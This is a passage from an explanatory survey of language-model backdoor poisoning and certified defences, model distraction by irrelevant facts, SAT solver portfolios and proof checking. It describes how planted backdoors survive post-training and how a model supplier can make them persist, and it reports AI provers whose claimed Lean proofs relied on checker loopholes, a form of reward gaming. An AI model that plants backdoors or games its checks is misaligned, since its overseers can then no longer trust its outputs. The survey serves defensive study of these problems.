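Filters have done poorly in other tests too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the filters it tested found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378.

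Another approach compares new data with a small set of trusted examples. According to *SAGE* (2026), an earlier study of five such methods found that they failed even when less than 1 per cent of the trusted set was poisoned. *SAGE* proposes keeping verified examples of both clean and poisoned data, since investigations of past attacks produce both.

### What robust statistics can guarantee

A training step averages the updates computed from many examples, and a single extreme value can distort an average. The five measurements 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median of 12. If an attacker replaces the 10 with 1,000, the mean rises to 210, and if they replace it with 1,000,000, the mean rises to 200,010. The median is 13 in both cases, because changing one value can move it only as far as a neighbouring measurement. An attacker needs to control three of the five values to set the median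 to any value they like.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately is not enough when the data have many dimensions. If the clean data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of *d* dimensions, and a share ε of all the points are planted, the attacker can shift each median by about 1.25ε. Together, these shifts move the estimate a distance of about 1.25ε√*d*. With 1 per cent of the points planted and 10,000 dimensions, that is about 1.25 standard deviations.

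In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues found fast algorithms that avoid this growth. For data of this kind, given enough of them, the error is at most

constant × ε√log(1/ε)

however many dimensions there are. With 1 per cent poison, this is about 0.02 times the constant. If all that is known about the clean data is a limit on their variance in every direction, the best possible guarantee is weaker, a constant times √ε.

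One of the algorithms uses the fact that a small group of points can move the mean far only by increasing the variance of the data in that direction. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, removes the most extreme points along it, and repeats until the data don't vary more than they should in any direction.

The guarantee protects an average, but a backdoor can work while barely changing any average. Draganov and colleagues tried SPECTRE, a backdoor filter based on robust statistics. After filtering, GPT-4.1 mini still named the attacker's chosen subject as its favourite in 36 to 82 per cent of answers, depending on the subject. Discarding or limiting extreme values can also remove useful information contained in rare examples. Halder and colleagues show mathematically that a looser limit keeps more of that information but gives poisoned data more influence.

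### Letting separately trained models vote

A voting scheme can give a guarantee about a single answer, backdoors included. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following:

1. Divide the training data into *k* slices, using a rule that looks only at the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each slice.
3. Give the answer that gets the most votes.

Adding or removing one example changes one slice, so it changes at most one vote. The attacker's best use of that vote is to move it from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the answer therefore survives any

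*r* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2, rounded down,

insertions or removals. If the runner-up would win a tie, subtract 1 from the gap first.

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 31 vote "ship", 12 "plane" and 7 something else. The gap is 19, so *r* is 9. If nine votes switch from "ship" to "plane", "ship" still leads by 22 to 21, but a tenth switch would put "plane" ahead. This holds however extreme or carefully designed the planted examples are, because the calculation assumes that each one completely controls its model.

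Altering a training example can change only one vote if the example stays in its slice. But under Levine and Feizi's rule, the alteration can move the example to a different slice. It then counts as one removal and one insertion, which can change two votes, so the photograph is safe against only four alterations.

The method loses accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

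| Dataset | Slices | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

An ordinary network gets about 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so tolerating nine changes among 50,000 images lowers accuracy by about 25 points. With more slices, the attacker has more votes to overturn, but on CIFAR-10 the models become so weak that the gaps between vote counts shrink. The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the images, using only the labels from its own slice. With 1,000 slices, this version reached 89.0 per cent accuracy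 on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 altered labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors only if the trigger cannot fool models trained on clean data. One refinement, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), is to use each example to train several models. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, there may not be much room for improvement, because voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn as efficiently as possible from their slices.

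In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the idea to language models. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, each on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request. The copies' vote was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to tamper with at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change the chosen tool. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single copy, although running enough processors in parallel could remove the delay.

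Longer answers are harder to guarantee, because each token affects all the later ones. With 20 slices and a simple vote, only about the first six tokens of an answer were safe against one change to the training data, and on average less than one token was safe against nine changes. Voting can still help where the guarantee no longer holds. When the researchers tampered with 10 per cent of the data in a real attack, the attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9 per cent against a single model to 5.7 per cent against the vote.

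These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could change every copy's vote. Protecting pretraining in the same way would require training much smaller models. To withstand 250 inserted documents, the vote needs a gap of about 500, and therefore at least 500 models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens from the 2025 experiment among 500 models would give each one 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

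### Does later training remove a backdoor?

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If this training removed backdoors, poisoned web pages would matter much less.

In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and that training on answers that directly opposed the planted behaviour worked faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the trigger worked less than 30 per cent of the time in GPT-3.5-turbo. In Pythia, an older open model, it almost never worked after about 2,000 examples. In both cases, though, the defenders knew which behaviour to train against.

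The agents that Hu and colleagues trained had no such help. In the most effective version of the attack, which poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0 per cent of prompts after fine-tuning on clean instructions, 91.3 per cent after training on human preferences and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Larger models were more vulnerable. After reinforcement learning, the figure was only 13.1 per cent for the smallest model and 51.9 per cent for the middle one. Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent after pretraining and the clean one 58.3 per cent.

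Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They planted a general preference for one company over another, with no trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data left about 40 per cent of the effect in their smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the two largest. The trigger may explain why the results differ. Ordinary training can weaken a preference that influences many answers, but it never activates a hidden trigger, so it does not correct the behaviour linked to it.

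Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that an attacker who supplies a model can also make its backdoor more likely to survive later training by developers who build software agents on it.

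## Language models given irrelevant or faulty information

A language model trained on clean data can still answer incorrectly because of an irrelevant detail in the question. In one school arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of those are rather small. How many kiwis does he have?

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem about counting kiwis, five of which are small. The size of a kiwi does not affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, worked out the 88 correctly but then subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models tended to turn statements into operations even when the question did not call for them. Many models, for example, treated any mention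 of a discount as a multiplication.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) looks for the source of such errors inside the model. It divides the model's computation into recognising the type of problem, planning the operations, matching numbers to them, and calculating. An irrelevant clause disrupts the planning, which depends on a particular set of attention heads (components that pass information between words). This fits the kiwi problem, where the models planned an unnecessary subtraction and then carried it out correctly.

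### Remembered problems and distracting facts

Most of this research starts from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to problems from this set to create GSM-IC. A model that wrote out its reasoning solved 72.4 per cent of the altered problems.

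A model may fail an altered problem because the new sentence distracts it, or because it had only memorized the original from its training data. Tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues help separate these causes. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, set conditions to keep the answers sensible, and generated 50 versions of each problem. A memorized answer is usually wrong once the numbers change. For a second test, GSM-NoOp, they added an irrelevant statement to the same templates.

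A model could pass the first test by remembering the method, so a second test adds clauses that change it. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25 per cent off bills over $10. The original method still gives $31, but the correct answer is now $18.

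| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The problems with an irrelevant statement also have new numbers, so the fair comparison is with the second column of scores. New numbers lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.1 points, and the irrelevant statement lowered it by a further 31.8. Gemma 2 9B's score fell by 7.9 points and then by a further 56.8. Remembered answers therefore explain little of the drop from the irrelevant statement. The small models did badly when the method changed, but o1-preview coped well. The small models' lower scores may not come from relying on remembered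 methods, because the harder problems also need more steps.

*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on 287 word problems. The most recent models were almost perfect on standard problems, which can be solved without considering the real-world situation. The models were weaker when the situation was problematic or made no sense. A classic example gives the number of sheep and goats on a ship and asks for the captain's age, and a pupil who has learned that every word problem has a numerical answer will respond with a number.

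### A lack of reasoning, or chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match problems to patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally. Part of their evidence was that scores varied between versions of the same problems. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of 100 problems were more than 12 points apart. Most models also scored lower on the new versions than on the originals.

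Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reply that such variation is normal. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of

√(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.79, this is about 4 points, and 50 such scores would typically span about 18 points. The observed spread was smaller, probably because the sets share templates.

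Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions when each model was tested separately, and one did significantly better. There was weak evidence of a decline across all the models together, but this may be because the new versions are harder. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic mistakes, even when the model has chosen the right operations.

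Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reanalysed 20 open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, and their results support much of this. They allowed for some templates being harder than others and found a significant change in eight models. They also confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers, which accounted for the change in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change stopped being significant when they reworded the prompt or asked for the solution as code.

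Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original problems as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. They concede that the declines are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. They also point out that two of their models added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, so arithmetic may not explain every decline.

Every model did significantly worse on problems with irrelevant statements, and Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that chance can't explain this. The dispute here is over whether the statements really are irrelevant. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small might mean that those five shouldn't be counted.

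In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation. Because the original GSM-NoOp problems are not public, the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new distracting statements, which gave 945 usable problems. They then used GPT-5.5 to classify each statement as irrelevant or ambiguous. For instance, it classified "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" as irrelevant, but a statement that an item had cost €12 in last month's sale as ambiguous. On all 945 problems, the drop was close to the one from 2024. On the 117 problems whose statements were classified as irrelevant, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

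One of the three models tested was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so better models are not the main reason that the drop disappeared. Ambiguity probably explains much of the original result. But GPT-5.5 may have rejected the statements that mislead language models, which would make the remaining test easy. A sample of 117 is also too small to rule out a drop of a few points. And some of the original errors are hard to attribute to ambiguity. One problem is to work out how much a customer should pay now for a list of items, and it mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

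### More distractors

Real problems may include many irrelevant facts. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that controls how many such facts each problem contains. A program generates a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It selects a path that leads to the answer, adds quantities off that path, and turns the graph into sentences. The program can then check every step of a model's solution against the selected path.

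On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43 per cent of the time with one distractor and 19 per cent with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26 to 2 per cent. These scores understate how often the models reached the right answer, because a solution with one wrong step counts as a failure even if its final answer is right. Accuracy on final answers stayed relatively high. The problems are also artificial. They list the numbers of shops on various campuses and use arithmetic modulo 5, so 4 × 4 = 1.

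Distractors can also lower accuracy on more natural problems. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added two distractors, each containing one number, to school problems in Bangla, and the accuracy of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20 per cent. Nobody appears to have checked these distractors for ambiguity in the way that *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* did, so ambiguity may explain part of the drop.

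### Faulty information from users and tools

An AI agent carries out tasks by using software tools, such as an airline's booking system. It gets information from the user and the tools, either of which may be unreliable. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied records of real interactions and identified five common kinds of noise from each source. In their examples, a passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the correct answer is one.

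| Source | Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous instructions | The passenger does not mention the reservation |
| User | Inconsistent instructions | The passenger thinks the limit is either one or three |
| User | Redundant information | The passenger repeats the request in different words |
| User | Topic drift | The passenger also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | The passenger asks about bringing one suitcase too many |
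| Tool | Execution failure | The booking system is unavailable |
| Tool | Incomplete response | The cabin class is missing |
| Tool | Erroneous output | The system gives the limit as three |
| Tool | Misleading signal | A note mentions that passengers often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundant information | The system adds timestamps and log numbers |

A language model generated this noise, following a prompt that Wang and colleagues refined to harm the performance of an agent based on OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. The noise is therefore not typical of everyday errors, and the results are closer to a worst case than to an average one. None of the noise is an attack, unlike malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

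The researchers added the noise to two sets of customer-service tasks, τ²-bench and VitaBench, and to questions that require searching for several facts. They tested 24 models, four times on each task. Some can run with or without "thinking", which means writing out a long chain of reasoning before acting. The table shows, in order, the percentage of tasks completed without noise, with tool noise and with user noise. The search questions had only tool noise, because they involve no conversation with a user.

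| Model | τ²-bench | VitaBench | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 81 / 61 / 72 | 53 / 45 / 45 | 49 / 37 |
| o3, thinking | 70 / 57 / 68 | 50 / 46 / 44 | 46 / 35 |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87 / 56 / 78 | 47 / 34 / 40 | 49 / 33 |
| Qwen3-Max | 57 / 34 / 51 | 36 / 23 / 23 | 31 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 73 / 57 / 65 | 51 / 41 / 41 | 35 / 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 / 48 / 64 | 48 / 40 / 39 | 34 / 29 |
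| GPT-4.1 | 56 / 30 / 50 | 41 / 31 / 33 | 29 / 27 |

Across all the models, noise lowered scores by an average of 20.8 per cent relative to the scores without it. The average drop was 24.1 per cent on VitaBench, 21.2 per cent on τ²-bench and 16.8 per cent on the search questions.

Tool noise generally did more harm than user noise, and execution failures did the most. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a badly worded request means but cannot infer a fact found only in the booking system. They name contradictory instructions as the worst kind of user noise and report that ambiguity did little harm, but in their retail tests ambiguity lowered every model's score more than contradiction did. Noise in the middle of a task usually did more damage than noise near the beginning or end, possibly because by then the agent had settled on a plan but still had important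 choices to make.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that thinking models were less robust in most settings. In the models' reasoning, they found that thinking models often mistook noise for an important clue and built an elaborate explanation around it. They attribute this to training data from which developers have removed the noise. o1-preview made a similar error when it used last year's prices, which were irrelevant to the problem.

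Their scores only partly support the comparison. Averaged over each group, tool noise lowered scores on τ²-bench by 31 per cent for thinking models and 38 per cent for the others. On VitaBench the losses were 20 and 26 per cent. Thinking models lost more only on the search questions, 22 per cent compared with 18. Small differences may also be unreliable, because three different models have identical results throughout one of the paper's detailed tables. The evidence shows that more reasoning does not remove the problem, but not that it makes agents more fragile. The account of invented explanations is plausible, but it comes from reading examples, not from an experiment that changed the training data.

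### Sampling several solutions and voting

A language model can give different solutions to the same problem when it chooses its words partly at random. Self-consistency samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. It needs no further training, but 20 samples require about 20 times as much computation as one.

Suppose each solution is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With five solutions, the chance that at least three are right is

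10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

With 21 solutions, the chance of a right majority rises to 97.4 per cent.

The errors are rarely independent, though, because the same model generates every solution after reading the same misleading sentence. Suppose a fifth of the problems contain a sentence that usually misleads the model, so each solution has a 10 per cent chance of being right on those problems and an 85 per cent chance on the rest. The average for a single solution is still 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 85 = 70 per cent, but voting helps much less.

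| Solutions sampled | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 80.0% |

Voting corrects nearly all the occasional mistakes on the ordinary problems but makes the wrong answer almost certain on the misleading ones. More samples cannot raise the score above 80 per cent, so the shared errors remove almost two thirds of the gain.

The results on GSM-IC suggest something similar. Shi and colleagues found that voting over 20 solutions raised accuracy from 72.4 to 88.1 per cent. Voting could have reached about 97 per cent if the errors had been independent. The right answer was among the 20 solutions for 99.7 per cent of the problems, but on many problems a wrong answer was more common.

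### Instructions, training and step checking

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which improved results on GSM-IC. However, the model must still work out which facts are irrelevant, which is the hard part. Worked examples were less successful. When Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant statement, Llama 3 8B's score did not change and Phi-3's fell slightly.

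Training on problems with distractors had a much larger effect. Here the noise is in the questions and the answers are correct, unlike in training with an unreliable grader. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems with either no distractors or different amounts of them. The table shows the share of test problems in which every step was right. The first two columns of scores are for problems of up to 15 steps, the range used in training, and the last column is for longer problems.

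| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, distractors | Over 15 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 6.9% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 18.6% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.3% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems and did not lower it on clean ones, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers clean accuracy. But the same program generated the training and test distractors, so the experiment does not show that the model would ignore other kinds of noise. The model also still failed most of the longer problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained Phi-3.5 on problems with one extra relevant clause. Phi-3.5 improved slightly on those problems but got worse on problems with two extra clauses.

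Checking intermediate steps can help a model find the right solution among its attempts. Yang and colleagues trained a process reward model, which scores partial solutions, on examples that included irrelevant facts and arithmetic errors. At each step, the solver generates several continuations, and a search program keeps those with the highest scores. This raised the accuracy of the solver trained with many distractors from 18.6 to 24.2 per cent on the longer problems, but only from 78.0 to 79.5 per cent on the shorter ones.

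A learned scorer can accept a bad step. Even a formal proof checker would accept 88 − 5 = 83 in the kiwi problem, because the subtraction is correct.

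## Logic solvers and proof checkers

A vote over a language model's answers can pick a wrong one even when the right one is among them. Logic solvers avoid this problem, because a computer can quickly check any solution they find.

A satisfiability problem, or SAT problem, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Suppose a school has to hold exams in art, biology and chemistry, each in the morning or the afternoon. Let *a*, *b* and *c* mean that the art, biology and chemistry exams are in the morning. If one pupil takes both art and biology, those exams need different times:

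(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*)

The first clause prevents the school from holding both in the afternoon, and the second from holding both in the morning. If another pupil takes biology and chemistry, the formula also needs (*b* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*). Holding biology in the morning and the others in the afternoon satisfies all four clauses. But if a third pupil takes art and chemistry, the formula also needs (*a* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *c*). No timetable then works, because the three exams need three different times and there are only two.

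A computer can try all eight combinations of values for three variables, but 300 variables have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so solvers need a better method. Systematic solvers guess the value of one variable, work out what follows, and go back when they reach a contradiction. Local search solvers give every variable a value and then change one at a time to satisfy more clauses. Local search can find a solution quickly, but it can't show that none exists.

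A systematic solver's speed depends heavily on its rule for choosing the next guess. In the first timetable, a guess about biology immediately settles the other two exams. A guess that settles nothing else leaves two cases, each almost as hard as the original, and 40 such guesses in a row leave about a trillion cases. A rule that chooses useful guesses for one family of formulas may not do so for another.

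In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2008) ran seven systematic solvers on problems from past competitions, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per problem. The table shows the share of problems that each of four solvers solved, excluding those that none of the seven solved.

| Solver | Random problems | Handmade problems | Industrial problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% |
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% |
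| Minisat 2.0 | 62% | 73% | 76% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% |

Someone who chose March_dl04 for its good average would have failed on more than half of the industrial problems.

### Choosing a solver for each problem

SATzilla is a portfolio, a program that combines several solvers. The version for handmade problems works as follows:

1. Run March_dl04 for 5 seconds. This solved 47.7 per cent of the problems.
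2. Run SAPS, a local search solver, for 2 seconds. This solved another 5.3 per cent of those that remained.
3. Measure 48 features of the problem, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and how far some one-second trial searches get.
4. Use the features to predict how long each of five solvers would take, and run the one with the shortest predicted time. If it crashes, run the next best.

The first three steps take about 12 seconds on average, or 1 per cent of the time limit. SAPS is a good second attempt because its running times are almost unrelated to those of March_dl04, so it often succeeds where March_dl04 is slow.

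Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each solver to predict the logarithm of its running time, because running times range from a fraction of a second to more than the 1,200-second limit. Counting runs that reached the limit as 1,200 seconds would make slow solvers look faster than they are, so the researchers used the model to estimate how long those runs would have taken and then trained it again. They also left two of the seven solvers out of the handmade version because, when predictions are imperfect, including a solver that is rarely the best choice can hurt performance more than it helps.

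The handmade collection began with 1,490 problems, but the researchers dropped those that none of the seven solvers could finish. Dietterich reports that on test problems from the rest, SATzilla solved 92 per cent within the limit, compared with 80 per cent for March_dl04, the best single solver. SATzilla therefore closed about 60 per cent of the gap between March_dl04 and a perfect selector, which would have solved them all. It gained less on industrial problems, where it solved 9 per cent more than the best single solver. Many of those problems are so large that measuring their features took over a minute, and SATzilla then fell back on a fixed choice.

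The predictions are based on past problems, so they may be poor for a new kind of problem. But a poor prediction usually just wastes time. Dietterich points out that it is possible to tell when a member of a SAT portfolio has found a solution, but not which of a group of learned classifiers is right.

### Portfolios in 2025 and 2026

Solver selection has largely disappeared from the main SAT competition for reasons other than poor performance. In *SATzilla Results from the Data Analysis Track of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011), SATzilla's developers wrote that they had made their point and no longer wanted to compete with solver writers, because doing so might discourage new work. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* now exclude pure portfolios of solvers by different groups, except in the cloud computing track. The competition's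 results are therefore little evidence of how good solver selection has become.

Researchers still work on algorithm selection, mainly on the features used to choose a solver for each problem. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) notes that hand-designed features take a lot of work to develop and often fail to carry over to other kinds of problem. One widely used tool measures 95 such features. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) replaces hand-designed features with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from text, and finds that these distinguish problems well enough to select solvers effectively.

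Another kind of portfolio avoids prediction by running different solvers in parallel until one finishes. These portfolios are becoming less varied. MallobSat, the top parallel solver in the 2025 SAT Competition, ran many nearly identical copies of one solver and shared learned clauses among them. Its developers, the SAtRes group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, call it "not a portfolio solver". According to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), it beat a rival by only 3 per cent on a score that combines speed with the number of problems solved.

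The 2026 version of MallobSat won by a larger margin. On 32 cores, it solved 300 problems within 1,000 seconds each, while the runner-up solved 282 (SAtRes, *Our FLoC 2026*, 2026). The best single-core solver solved 276 within 5,000 seconds each. On 800 cores, MallobSat solved 301 within 200 seconds each, so 25 times as many cores made it faster but hardly increased the number of problems it solved.

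Some variety remains. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a few local search solvers among the copies, and a chain of different programs that simplify the formula first. One of these programs looks for symmetries. For example, if a school has two identical exam rooms, swapping them turns any timetable into an equivalent one, so the solver needs to consider only one of the two timetables.

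### Proving that there is no solution

Checking a proposed timetable takes one pass through the clauses to see that each contains at least one true item. If a solver reports that no timetable exists, there is no solution to check, and a bug may have made it skip the part of the search that contained a valid timetable. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's results page for a related kind of problem, *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), warns that such an answer "is not reliable" because the only check was whether another solver had found a solution. Random testing, which runs a solver on many generated formulas and looks for wrong answers, can expose bugs but can't show that none remain.

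The remedy is for the solver to write down a proof. For the three exams, two steps are enough:

1. *a* must be true. If it were false, (*a* or *b*) would make *b* true and (*a* or *c*) would make *c* true, which breaks (not *b* or not *c*).
2. The formula has no solution. Since *a* is true, (not *a* or not *b*) makes *b* false and (not *a* or not *c*) makes *c* false, which breaks (*b* or *c*).

Each step of the proof adds a clause that the solver has learned. To check the step, a program assumes the clause is false and follows the forced consequences until some other clause becomes false. This requires no guessing, so the checker needs none of the complicated code that makes solvers fast. In a format called LRAT, the proof also lists the clauses to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

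According to the SAT Competition's *Output Format*, solvers in the main track must write such a proof to a file, and entrants can choose among several checkers. Typically, an unverified program first converts the proof into a more detailed form, and then a small checker that its developers have mathematically proved correct checks the result. A bug in the first program can make the checker reject a valid proof, but not accept an invalid one.

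Proofs take time and memory. The 2025 SAT Competition allowed solvers 5,000 seconds and checkers 45,000, and counted a problem as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking usually takes about as long as solving, though LRAT proofs are much faster to check. Some large proofs caused memory problems.

The need for proofs also restricts the methods a solver can use. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* include an experimental track for techniques that can't yet produce certificates. SAtRes also entered a version of MallobSat that checks its proofs while it runs, and this version performed significantly worse than the fast one. The developers had to replace MallobSat's usual internal solver with one that could log proofs in the right form, which may explain part of the difference. PalRUP, a newer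 proof format, supports both producing and checking proofs in parallel.

Certificates are especially useful when nobody fully understands the solver. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a language model write all the code of a solver for formulas about equality. The solver was competitive on standard problems and passed their tests for correctness. It also produced proofs for some problems without a solution, but the model appeared unable to implement complete proof output, so users have to trust the solver's code on the remaining problems.

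### Checking proofs written by AI

SAT formulas are too limited for most mathematics, so mathematicians and AI systems write statements and proofs in languages such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Most of Lean lies outside the kernel, including the "tactics" that fill in routine steps. As long as the kernel checks the finished proof, a bug in a tactic or nonsense from a language model can't make a false theorem pass.

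That condition can fail, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, show in a study of the problem sets that developers use to test AI provers. They describe several loopholes:

- **Added axioms.** Lean accepts an axiom without proof. If a file declares the problem itself as an axiom, a prover can "solve" it by citing it. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", can have the same effect.
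- **Compiled code.** A command called native_decide settles a question by running a compiled program. The user then has to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.
- **A bug outside the kernel.** In older versions of Lean, a tactic called apply? could report success although the theorem had not passed the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

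These loopholes matter more when a prover learns by reinforcement, because training rewards whatever the checker accepts. Lean's community has released `comparator`, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. It allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects risky shortcuts such as `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using such strict checks in both training and testing, and keeping Lean up to date, since `comparator` doesn't protect against every bug like the one in `apply?`.

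### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel establishes only that a proof proves the formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. SAT solvers have the same limit. If a school encodes its timetable but forgets that one pupil takes both art and chemistry, the solver can return a timetable that satisfies every clause and still schedules the two classes at the same time.

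Lean has traps of its own, because its operations always return a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined or needs a different kind of number. Division by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. The equation (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* is true in ordinary mathematics, but it cannot be proved for all natural numbers in Lean because it fails at 0, where 0 − 1 gives 0 and adding 1 gives 1. Conversely, the claim "some number *x* has 1/*x* = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts *x* = 0 as a proof.

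Translators also leave out conditions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. Other translations include conditions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem is then vacuously true.

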